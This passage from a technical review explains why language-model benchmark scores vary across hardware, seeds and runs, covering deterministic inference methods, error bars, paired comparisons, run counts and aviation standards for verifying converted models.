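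Yuan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model answered at temperature zero in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so this amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

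Answer length varied more. For the same model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of answer length for a question averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, though the reasoning models were also allowed much longer answers. If a researcher finds that a method shortens a model's reasoning by 1,000 tokens, a change of GPU could be the cause.

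More precise arithmetic removed most of this variation. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 was the same in all 12 configurations. On MATH500, 99.6% of its answers differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, but only 5.8% did in 32-bit. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. If there is enough computing power, they prefer several runs at a higher temperature, reported with the average and error bars. The paper also exists under a second title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, so readers may mistake the two versions for separate experiments.

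He's post quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistaken explanation about parallel threads. Their measurements hold under either explanation, since changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs can change the order of the additions. Batch-invariant kernels would remove only part of the spread they measured, because these kernels make the answer independent of the load on one setup, and Yuan and colleagues also changed the setup.

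Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at token probabilities instead of the text. They ran prompts 50 times alongside other prompts on four types of GPU, using four models, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

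Softmax explains the pattern, because the probabilities of two candidate tokens depend on the gap between their logits. An error of 0.1 in that gap moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but moves 99% only to about 99.1%. The errors were similar in size for all the models and GPUs, so Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' scores vary more because those models write longer answers or choose more often between tokens with similar probabilities. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run. If this works, it would take much less computation than 50 runs.

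Yuan and colleagues found that smaller batches gave less stable probabilities, while Fu and colleagues found the opposite. The reason may be that the two studies measured different things. At each batch size, Yuan and colleagues compared results across types and numbers of GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used one GPU and repeated the run with other prompts in the batch. Neither result justifies a general rule that large or small batches are safer.

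### What determinism costs

Besides batch-invariant kernels, there are two ways to get repeatable outputs while keeping most of the ordinary, faster kernels.

CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, processes each prompt alone, then fills up the batch with dummy requests during token generation so that the kernels always receive a batch of the same size. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun handles the few exceptions separately.

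LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate tokens in the normal way and checks them afterwards:

1. The server generates a run of candidate tokens, 32 to 64 for example, with its ordinary kernels.
2. It recomputes them in a separate pass that always has the same size, and so always adds in the same order.
3. It keeps the candidates up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point, and discards the rest.
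4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, so that old rounding differences can't affect later tokens, and carries on from there.

Users see only checked tokens. They can choose determinism for each request, whereas SGLang's deterministic mode applies to the whole batch. When one of 11 requests needed determinism, SGLang's mode cut the server's output from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

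| Option | What repeats | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | All outputs on one setup, if the kernels cover the model in use | 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work (Thinking Machines Lab); 24–36% lower throughput in SGLang (Gond and colleagues); up to 74% lower throughput (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Constant batch size (CoRun) | All outputs on one setup | 32.6 milliseconds per step, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels |
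| Checking afterwards (LLM-42) | Outputs of the requests that ask for it, on one setup | 911 tokens per second instead of 931 when one request in 11 asks |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Most outputs, even across the GPUs tested | Twice the memory and time of BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) |
| Accepting variation | No single output, but the average settles down | More runs |

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use, so that the arithmetic is done in 32 bits. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit, and no more than 3.4% of its answers differed between configurations.

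These slowdowns were measured on different models and chips, mostly by people with a method of their own to promote. Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, for example, both find batch-invariant kernels slow and present alternatives to them. By contrast, *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its own deterministic kernels add only about 1.8% to response times. Part of the usual slowdown is probably due to unfinished engineering, since a better attention kernel cut Thinking Machines Lab's time from 55 seconds to 42.

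Percentages can also change meaning as people pass them on. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels reduce throughput by about 61.5%. The kernels increased the run time from 26 seconds to 42, which is 61.5% more time but only 38% less throughput.

For a benchmark that one group runs on its own machines, batch-invariant kernels or LLM-42 are probably worth the slowdown, because the group can then trace any change in the score to a change it made. They don't help much when someone with different GPUs needs to get the same answers. CoRun's guarantee, for example, explicitly excludes other hardware, kernel versions and number formats. 32-bit arithmetic is better for that purpose, though it makes differences rare rather than impossible.

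### Training

Training is harder to repeat. FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, uses atomic adds when it calculates how to adjust the weights, so the order in which the additions finish can change the sums. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a version that avoids this but needs 40% more arithmetic. Each small difference changes the weights that the next step starts from. Because fully deterministic training can be very slow, researchers usually train several times and report the overall results.

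Rounding causes a separate problem in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Usually one program generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment with mathematics problems, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this difference. Training ran smoothly with either a standard statistical correction or deterministic programs whose results matched to the last bit.

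### The dispute over determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that enforcing determinism does harm. A language model defines probabilities over many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the others. They report that testing one deterministic answer per prompt misses rare dangerous outputs that sampling many answers reveals. A model that gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers at an ordinary temperature may well refuse every time when tested at temperature zero.

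This is a good argument against testing only at temperature zero, but not against a fixed order of additions. Qin and colleagues define determinism for a given prompt and a given starting state of the random number generator, and CoRun ties the random numbers to each request. A tester can therefore still sample 1,000 answers with 1,000 seeds. If answer 613 is dangerous, she can reproduce it by reusing its seed, then check whether a fix works. Without determinism, she may never be able to reproduce a dangerous answer she has logged.

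Joshi and colleagues point out that repeatability also helps an attacker, whose successful prompt will keep working. That is a real drawback, though an attacker can often try again. They also accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits. Most of the time, though, they want the distribution of answers to stay stable, and rounding noise is a poor way to learn about that distribution. The 992-to-8 split in the Feynman experiment, for example, depended on the load on the server and wasn't an estimate of the probability the model assigned to each wording.

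*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) argues that identical text is the wrong goal for programming agents in regulated software development. Before a run, the developers list the properties that later steps depend on, such as tested behaviour, new dependencies and security findings. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on all of these properties, even if the code differs. The agent can produce its result in any way, but the result becomes part of the official software only if it passes a check that the developers fixed in advance. Irreversible actions may need a check before the agent takes them.

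For most practical work this is the more sensible standard, and it is much easier to meet than making every token repeat. But it depends on what is on the list. If memory use isn't, two programs can count as equivalent even though one of them will crash the server. Mandl and colleagues also want developers to keep a record of each run, which shows how a result came about. But a record doesn't let anyone rerun the same case with one thing changed, which is where exact repetition is most useful.

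### Repeatable and still wrong

Qin and colleagues say that their definition doesn't require correct outputs. A server that loads a damaged copy of the weights can return the same wrong logits every time.

A repeatable answer may still change when the prompt changes slightly. If "have" is 0.01 percentage points more likely than "know", a model running with a batch-invariant kernel makes the same choice every time it receives that exact prompt. Adding a comma changes the probabilities, and "know" may become the more likely word. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed substantially more often on paraphrased or reordered ones. Testers therefore have to vary the prompt to find out whether an answer is stable, because a deterministic server always returns the same text for the same prompt.

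## How much a score varies between runs

Fixing every seed and kernel makes a score repeatable, but the same experiment could still have given many other scores. Developers could have trained the model with another seed or split of the data. Testers could have sampled new answers from the same model, used other questions, reworded the prompt or changed a setting such as temperature. The claim being tested determines which of these a tester has to vary.

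| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| This training method is better than that one | Training runs (seed, data order, data split) and test questions |
| This finished model is better than that one at this kind of problem | Answers and test questions |
| This finished model gets these 30 questions right half the time | Answers only |
| This finished model does well however people phrase the question | Answers, questions, prompt wording and settings |

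A researcher who recommends a training method needs to train with it more than once, because other people will use it to make new models, but a company choosing between two finished models doesn't need to retrain them, because it will use the weights it has. *Let's Play Again* (2019) draws this distinction for programs that learn to play Atari games. Researchers often trained several programs to account for luck in training, but paid less attention to how much a single trained program's scores varied.

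### Two studies behind current practice

Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

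That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole training curve and neighbouring points from the same run are not independent. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of those groups will differ by chance. But five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also ran more trials and reported only the best ones.

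Scores also depended on the implementation. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on the running robot with the same settings. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measured each source of variation on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding, by changing it 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the random starting weights, which is what most researchers vary, usually caused less than half as much. Repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights. The total variation was comparable to the improvements claimed in published papers.

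The effects of different sources of randomness can't simply be added up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of their loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Either change alone seems to be enough to make training proceed differently.

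Bouthillier and colleagues say that if a model is supplied already trained, for example over the internet, the only remaining source of variation is the test data. That is true of an image classifier that always gives the same photograph the same label, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question.

### Thirty questions

If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

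√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far the score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every benchmark score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

If a model answers half of the 30 AIME'24 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either way, from 32% to 68%, and many published improvements are too small to move a score outside that range.

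Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each on AIME'24 and two other mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Fifteen points seems too high for a standard deviation, because random sampling on AIME'24's 30 questions shouldn't give much more than 9.1, and the largest value for AIME'24 in their results table is 8.9. The 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst seeds.

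Settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature shifted average scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on five different computing clusters changed one model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Leaving out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. Testers have no reason to average over settings unless a claim is meant to cover many of them. They should choose the settings in advance and report them.

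Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using reinforcement learning. The OpenRS team had reported gains of 10–15%. Over ten seeds on AIME'24, the original model averaged 28.7%, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Among the re-tested models, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks, averaging 37.0% on AIME'24.

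Another of the models, STILL-3, averaged 34.7%, six points above the original. The standard deviations between seeds were 5.5 and 4.8 points, and averaging ten seeds divides each by √10, so the lead is about 2.6 standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless classify STILL-3 as not significantly better than the original. On AIME'25, the next year's competition, its lead was 1.7 points, less than one standard error. Running ten seeds gave a fairly precise average for the 30 questions of 2024, but that average wasn't enough to tell whether the lead would carry over to other questions.

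Agents have the same problem on larger benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified's 500 programming tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A two-point gain based on one run of each system may therefore be due to chance.

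### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 answers, but these are worth much less than answers to 300 different questions. A model that can't solve a problem will usually fail it all ten times. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If the model always succeeds or always fails on each question, r is 1 and the repeats add nothing. If every question is equally hard for it, r is 0 and each repeat counts in full. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones.

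Hochlehnert and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of r. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 52.3% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds. The standard error for one answer to each question is 9.1 points. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so sampling different answers accounts for about half of the total variance (40 out of 83). The other half comes from which questions are on the test, so r is about 0.5. With ten answers per question,

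1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and 300/5.5 ≈ 55.

The standard error is then 6.8 points, whereas treating the 300 answers as independent would give 2.9. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce the 6.8 to about 6.5, so a tester who wants a more precise estimate of mathematical ability needs more questions.

Related questions need the same correction. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in French may well get it wrong in German. Miller found that correcting for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

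Training runs can be correlated in this way too. Bouthillier and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for repeated training after a single hyperparameter search, where the runs are correlated because they share any luck in that search. When only the starting weights varied, 100 runs were equivalent to at most about two fully independent ones. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100, depending on the task, with no extra compute. Repeating the search for every run would have taken 1,070 hours instead of 21. Holding the data split fixed to reduce noise is therefore counterproductive, at least when the claim is about a method.

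Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At ordinary temperature, the variance per question is 1/4 for a single answer, and averaging repeated answers can reduce it towards 1/12. At temperature zero, the model gives its more probable answer every time, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many times the tester repeats each question. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of being right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at ordinary temperature and 75% at zero.

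### Two models on the same questions

A paired comparison is the right way to compare two models that answered the same questions. It takes the difference between their scores on each question, then averages these differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the chance variation from the choice of questions affects both scores equally. The standard error of one model's score is the wrong measure for the comparison because it includes this shared variation, which taking differences removes.

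For example, suppose two models answer the same 500 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 300 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 |

A scores 70% and B 66%. If a different sample of questions had produced each score, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) ≈ 2.9 points,

and the 95% interval for A's lead would run from about −2 to 10 points. It includes zero, so the comparison would be inconclusive.

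In the paired comparison, the difference is zero on the 420 questions where the models agree, +1 on 50 and −1 on 30. The standard error is

√((80/500 − 0.04²)/500) ≈ 1.8 points,

and the interval runs from about 0.5 to 7.5. The same answers now give reasonable evidence that A is better, without any further testing. But a reader can't do this calculation from two published percentages. That is a good reason to release the result for every question, or at least, as Miller suggests, the paired standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

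*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", which comes from randomness in sampling answers, from "data noise", which comes from having a limited set of questions. Pairing reduces data noise but doesn't remove prediction noise. Sampling several answers per question reduces prediction noise, and using both methods can sometimes make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

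### Three completions out of ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, completed it in six of ten.

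Going from three completions in ten attempts to six in ten doubles the success rate, but two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. This estimate comes from Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for counts this small. The test takes the nine completions in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two checkpoints at least this unevenly. The probability is 0.185 for splits in the observed direction, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to p ≈ 0.37.

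The test doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal, because ten attempts with each are too few to detect most real differences. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Other evidence also suggests that the newer checkpoint is better. It completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. That comparison is weak on its own, since even ten failures in ten attempts by the earlier checkpoint would give p ≈ 0.21. AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger overall. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early version from a "much stronger" April version, though its account relies partly on AISI's tests. The newer checkpoint is probably more capable, but the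 difference between three and six completions on the first simulation adds little support for that conclusion.

Ten attempts at one simulated network all repeat the same task. A hundred more would measure the success rate on that network precisely but reveal little about other networks. For its estimates on a larger set of short tasks, AISI calculates error bars by randomly resampling both the tasks and the runs, which accounts for chance in which tasks were chosen and in how each run went.

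### Choosing the number of runs

A tester should first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, δ, then do a few trial runs to estimate the standard deviation between runs, σ. The number of runs needed for each of two systems is about

16 × (σ/δ)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is 1.5 points, as in the SWE-bench Verified study, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each system and a one-point difference takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same two numbers from earlier research on that benchmark. On AIME'24, where σ is often about 5, detecting a three-point difference would take about 44 runs of each system.

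The result depends on the estimate of σ, and three trial runs give a poor estimate. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks, which is a sensible minimum. The tester should also fix the number of runs before looking at the results, because adding runs until the difference looks significant produces too many false positives.

The number of questions also matters when a claim is about new questions. Miller gives a formula for how many are needed and calculates that a paired test needs 969 to detect a three-point difference, so he suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. He seems to have made an arithmetic error, because he puts the variance of the paired differences at 1/9, but his stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. His figures are only illustrative, and a benchmark with 30 questions is far too small by either calculation.

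### When retraining costs too much

Nobody can train a very large language model ten times to get an error bar, and this limits what the developer can claim. With a single training run, a developer can show with ordinary error bars that the finished model is better than another finished model, but one run is weak evidence that the new training method caused the improvement.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly from seed to seed. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed.

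Researchers who can't repeat every experiment can repeat only the comparison that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from learning artificial languages, made of patterns such as matching brackets, before ordinary text. Its main comparison used three seeds and models with 3 billion weights. The ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of benchmarks, and training on the artificial languages first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain varied less than the scores because each gain was measured between two models with the same seed. Three seeds are enough for an effect that large and steady. On a grammar benchmark, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

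*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied the same technique in several languages, with three runs of each setup. Results varied unexpectedly widely between runs of the same setup, both in its smallest models (154 million weights) and in larger ones. Gains were fairly consistent for English but not across languages in general, so the steady result at 3 billion weights may not extend to other languages.

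Researchers can also study variation on smaller models. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new seeds each, and released the results. Some runs were outliers, which a study with two or three seeds could easily miss. A much larger model, however, may vary by a different amount.

Repeating only the end of training takes even less compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last 10% of training three times for a model with 1.6 billion weights, using different data each time. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. But all three versions shared their starting weights and the first 90% of training, so this probably underestimates how much complete runs would differ.

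Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually takes little enough compute that developers can repeat the whole run. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on a range of language tasks. The variance in accuracy was 18.22 on one task and 0.07 on another, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 points. A developer therefore can't reuse an error bar from another task, even for the same model and training method.

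## Moving a trained model to other software and hardware

An error bar describes the model that was tested, but users often run a converted copy. To run a model on a phone or in a helicopter, engineers export it to another file format, often store its weights at lower precision, and compile it for a different chip. Each step can change the outputs, but the copy keeps the original's name and often its published score.

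### From training software to target

Models are often exported to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores the weights and a list of operations but leaves out anything used only in training. The export tool has to match every operation in the training software to an ONNX operation that does the same thing. It can't match them by name alone, because two programs can use the same name for different operations.

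*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* gives an example of how two popular training programs, Keras and PyTorch, differ. Max pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping only the largest number in each small window. If the windows don't fit the grid evenly, the software pads the edges. Keras pads only the right and bottom, while PyTorch adds the same amount of padding on opposite sides.

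Suppose a row contains 1, 5, 2, 8, 3 and each window covers two numbers. With Keras's padding, the windows are (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3), and the result is 5, 8, 3. With one number of padding at each end, as in PyTorch, the windows are (1), (5, 2) and (8, 3), and the result is 1, 5, 8. Both results have three numbers, so an export tool that confuses the two conventions produces a model that runs without an error message. The correct conversion needs a separate padding operation before the pooling.

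Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in a coarser format. An 8-bit integer has only 256 values, so engineers choose a step size for each group of weights and round every weight to the nearest multiple of it. With a step of 0.01, the integers cover weights from −1.28 to 1.27, and a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. But if a single weight in the group is 12.7, the step has to be 0.1, which rounds 0.034 to zero and can do the same to many other small weights. Engineers reduce this error by using smaller groups, each with its own step size.

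A code generator then translates the model into a programming language such as C. It usually approximates functions like tanh with a polynomial, which can be accurate for some inputs and useless for others. For example, x − x³/3 is very close to tanh(x) at x = 0.1, but at x = 2 it gives −0.67 instead of 0.96. A competent generator would use a better formula or apply this one only to small inputs, but someone has to check that it did.

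A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and its choices can change the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. Many chips also have a "fused multiply-add" instruction, which rounds only once, after the subtraction, and gives 0.0001. The compiler decides which method to use, so the same C code can produce different outputs when the compiler settings change. Valot and colleagues turned off optimisation when they compiled their generated code.

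Some steps still need manual work. One of Valot and colleagues' models used an operation called LSTM, which processes a sequence while carrying information forward from earlier items. None of the code generators they considered supported it, so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that version. Rebuilding a network by hand can introduce mistakes that no export tool would make, so this version needed checking against the original as much as an automatically converted one would.

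### How aviation treats the copy

The draft standard ED-324 divides development into two stages, linked by a description of the trained model. Engineers first design, train and verify the model. They then use the description to build the onboard version, called the target model, which includes the implementation and the hardware, software and configuration that run it. They also verify that the target model is a faithful copy, so copying has its own requirements and evidence.

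Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing the document together, and SAE's number for it is ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from that August, gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026.

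According to the slides, the first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after deployment. It will also exclude aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has published more detailed expectations in a concept paper for early applicants. Issue 02 lists numbered objectives, several of which concern the copy:

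- The manufacturer identifies every conversion and optimisation made after training, along with the tools involved, and validates its effect on the model's behaviour (IMP-04).
- It lists the properties that the copy must keep and verifies that no step has harmed them, within tolerances it set beforehand (IMP-01 and IMP-06).
- It identifies the differences between the training platform and the one used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries, and assesses their possible effects (IMP-07).
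- It measures the copy's performance on the test set and checks how the copy responds to noisy inputs and adverse conditions (IMP-08 to IMP-10).

The third of these, on platform differences, doesn't apply if the manufacturer verifies all of the model's properties on the target platform. EASA also says that existing guidance doesn't account for some features of GPUs, so manufacturers will need new guidance to use GPUs in aircraft.

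Under these objectives, a manufacturer can skip fewer tests on the target than Valot and colleagues suggest. Even after showing that its copy is faithful, Issue 02 still requires it to run the target model on the test set and test the model's stability and robustness. A good comparison between copy and original can explain why the two sets of results agree, or help find the fault if they don't, but it can't replace the results from the target.

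The rules may also change. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper until 12 August. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period for those regulations had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded.

American regulators have started from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The Federal Aviation Administration agreed with the company on what evidence it would accept for this one function, which it chose partly because the pilot can ignore the advice.

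In Europe, approval of a model on one computer doesn't automatically extend to another. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, a manufacturer that changes the hardware or software platform has to analyse the effects and work out which objectives it must meet again. Most companies that put models in phone apps have no comparable obligation, although they may support many more kinds of device.

### Four levels of description

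An instruction to "copy the model exactly" is ambiguous unless it specifies how much of the computation has to match. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each adding detail to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0: mathematics | The operations, on exact real numbers | Number format and all rounding |
| SL1: number formats | The format of each number, and what happens when a result is too large for it | Order of operations and approximations of functions |
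| SL2: operations | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the formula for functions such as tanh | Which hardware units and registers do the work |
| SL3: execution | The hardware operations and the rounding at each step | Nothing: the outputs match to the last bit |

SL1 has to cover results that are too large for their number format, because chips may handle them differently. For example, the largest value of a signed 8-bit integer is 127, so the format can't represent the result of 127 + 1. One chip may return 127 and another −128, even though both follow the same mathematical description.

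ONNX more or less meets SL0, according to Valot and colleagues, although the definitions of some operations lack critical details. It doesn't reach SL1, because it specifies number formats but not what should happen when a result is out of range. Two teams can currently implement the same ONNX file correctly and get different outputs. A working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-critical uses.

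*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* interprets the draft standard as requiring the target to reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. That would be the easiest result to defend, since identical outputs are equally accurate. But engineers would have to work out every detail of how the training software does its arithmetic, and do so again whenever they adopt a new version. Valot and colleagues consider this too much work. EASA's concept paper also allows tolerances. For a model that estimates a physical quantity, it is hard to see how matching the last bit of the output would improve safety.

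### The error budget

If the outputs may differ, someone has to decide by how much. Valot and colleagues' answer is to work backwards from the requirement.

Suppose the average absolute error must be at most 0.07, and the trained model's is 0.053. If none of the copy's outputs differs from the original's by more than 0.017, the copy's average error can't exceed 0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07, so it also meets the requirement. Valot and colleagues consider the model's semantics preserved if the copy meets every requirement that the designers verified.

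To measure a trained model's accuracy, its designers need inputs with known correct answers, which can be expensive to collect. Engineers who copy the model to other software or hardware only compare the copy's outputs with the original's, so they can use as many unlabelled inputs as they like.

Other measures need other formulas. A classifier gives each category a score and chooses the category with the highest one. If that score is ahead of the next highest by more than twice the error permitted in each score, no permitted error can change the choice. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and for 20 of those the gap between the top two scores is 0.02 or less. If each score in the copy is within 0.01 of the original, the copy labels at least 930 images correctly. Engineers can repeat this count with different permitted errors to find the largest one that still meets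 the requirement.

A common measure of accuracy for a model that draws boxes around objects is overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model predicts an 80 by 80 box in the same corner, the overlap is 64%, which counts as a detection if the threshold is 50%. If a copy of the model makes each side 5 pixels shorter, the overlap is about 56% and the box still counts. If it makes each side 10 pixels shorter, the overlap is 49% and the box no longer counts.

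### An aircraft-weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 inputs, such as flight measurements, over 16 time steps. They had 4,288 test examples and eight accuracy requirements. The tightest required an R² of at least 0.83, and the trained model scored 0.841. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

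R² is 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the average squared error and V is the variance of the true values. If the original is wrong by δ on some input, and the copy's output differs from the original's by e, the copy's squared error is

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2δe + e².

Copying therefore adds 2δe + e² to the squared error. Valot and colleagues limit the average of this increase to

2ε|b| + ε²,

where ε is the largest difference between the two models' outputs and b is the original's bias, its average error when overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

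The published figures are enough to check the limit on ε that Valot and colleagues give. The original's MSE is 0.005, so V is about 0.005/(1 − 0.841), or 0.031. R² can fall by 0.011, so the MSE can rise by about 0.011 × 0.031 = 0.00035. With a bias of −0.017, this allows an ε of about 0.008, which matches their limit.

They then ran the model in several number formats and recorded the largest difference from the original.

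| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, hand-built version on an embedded computer | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
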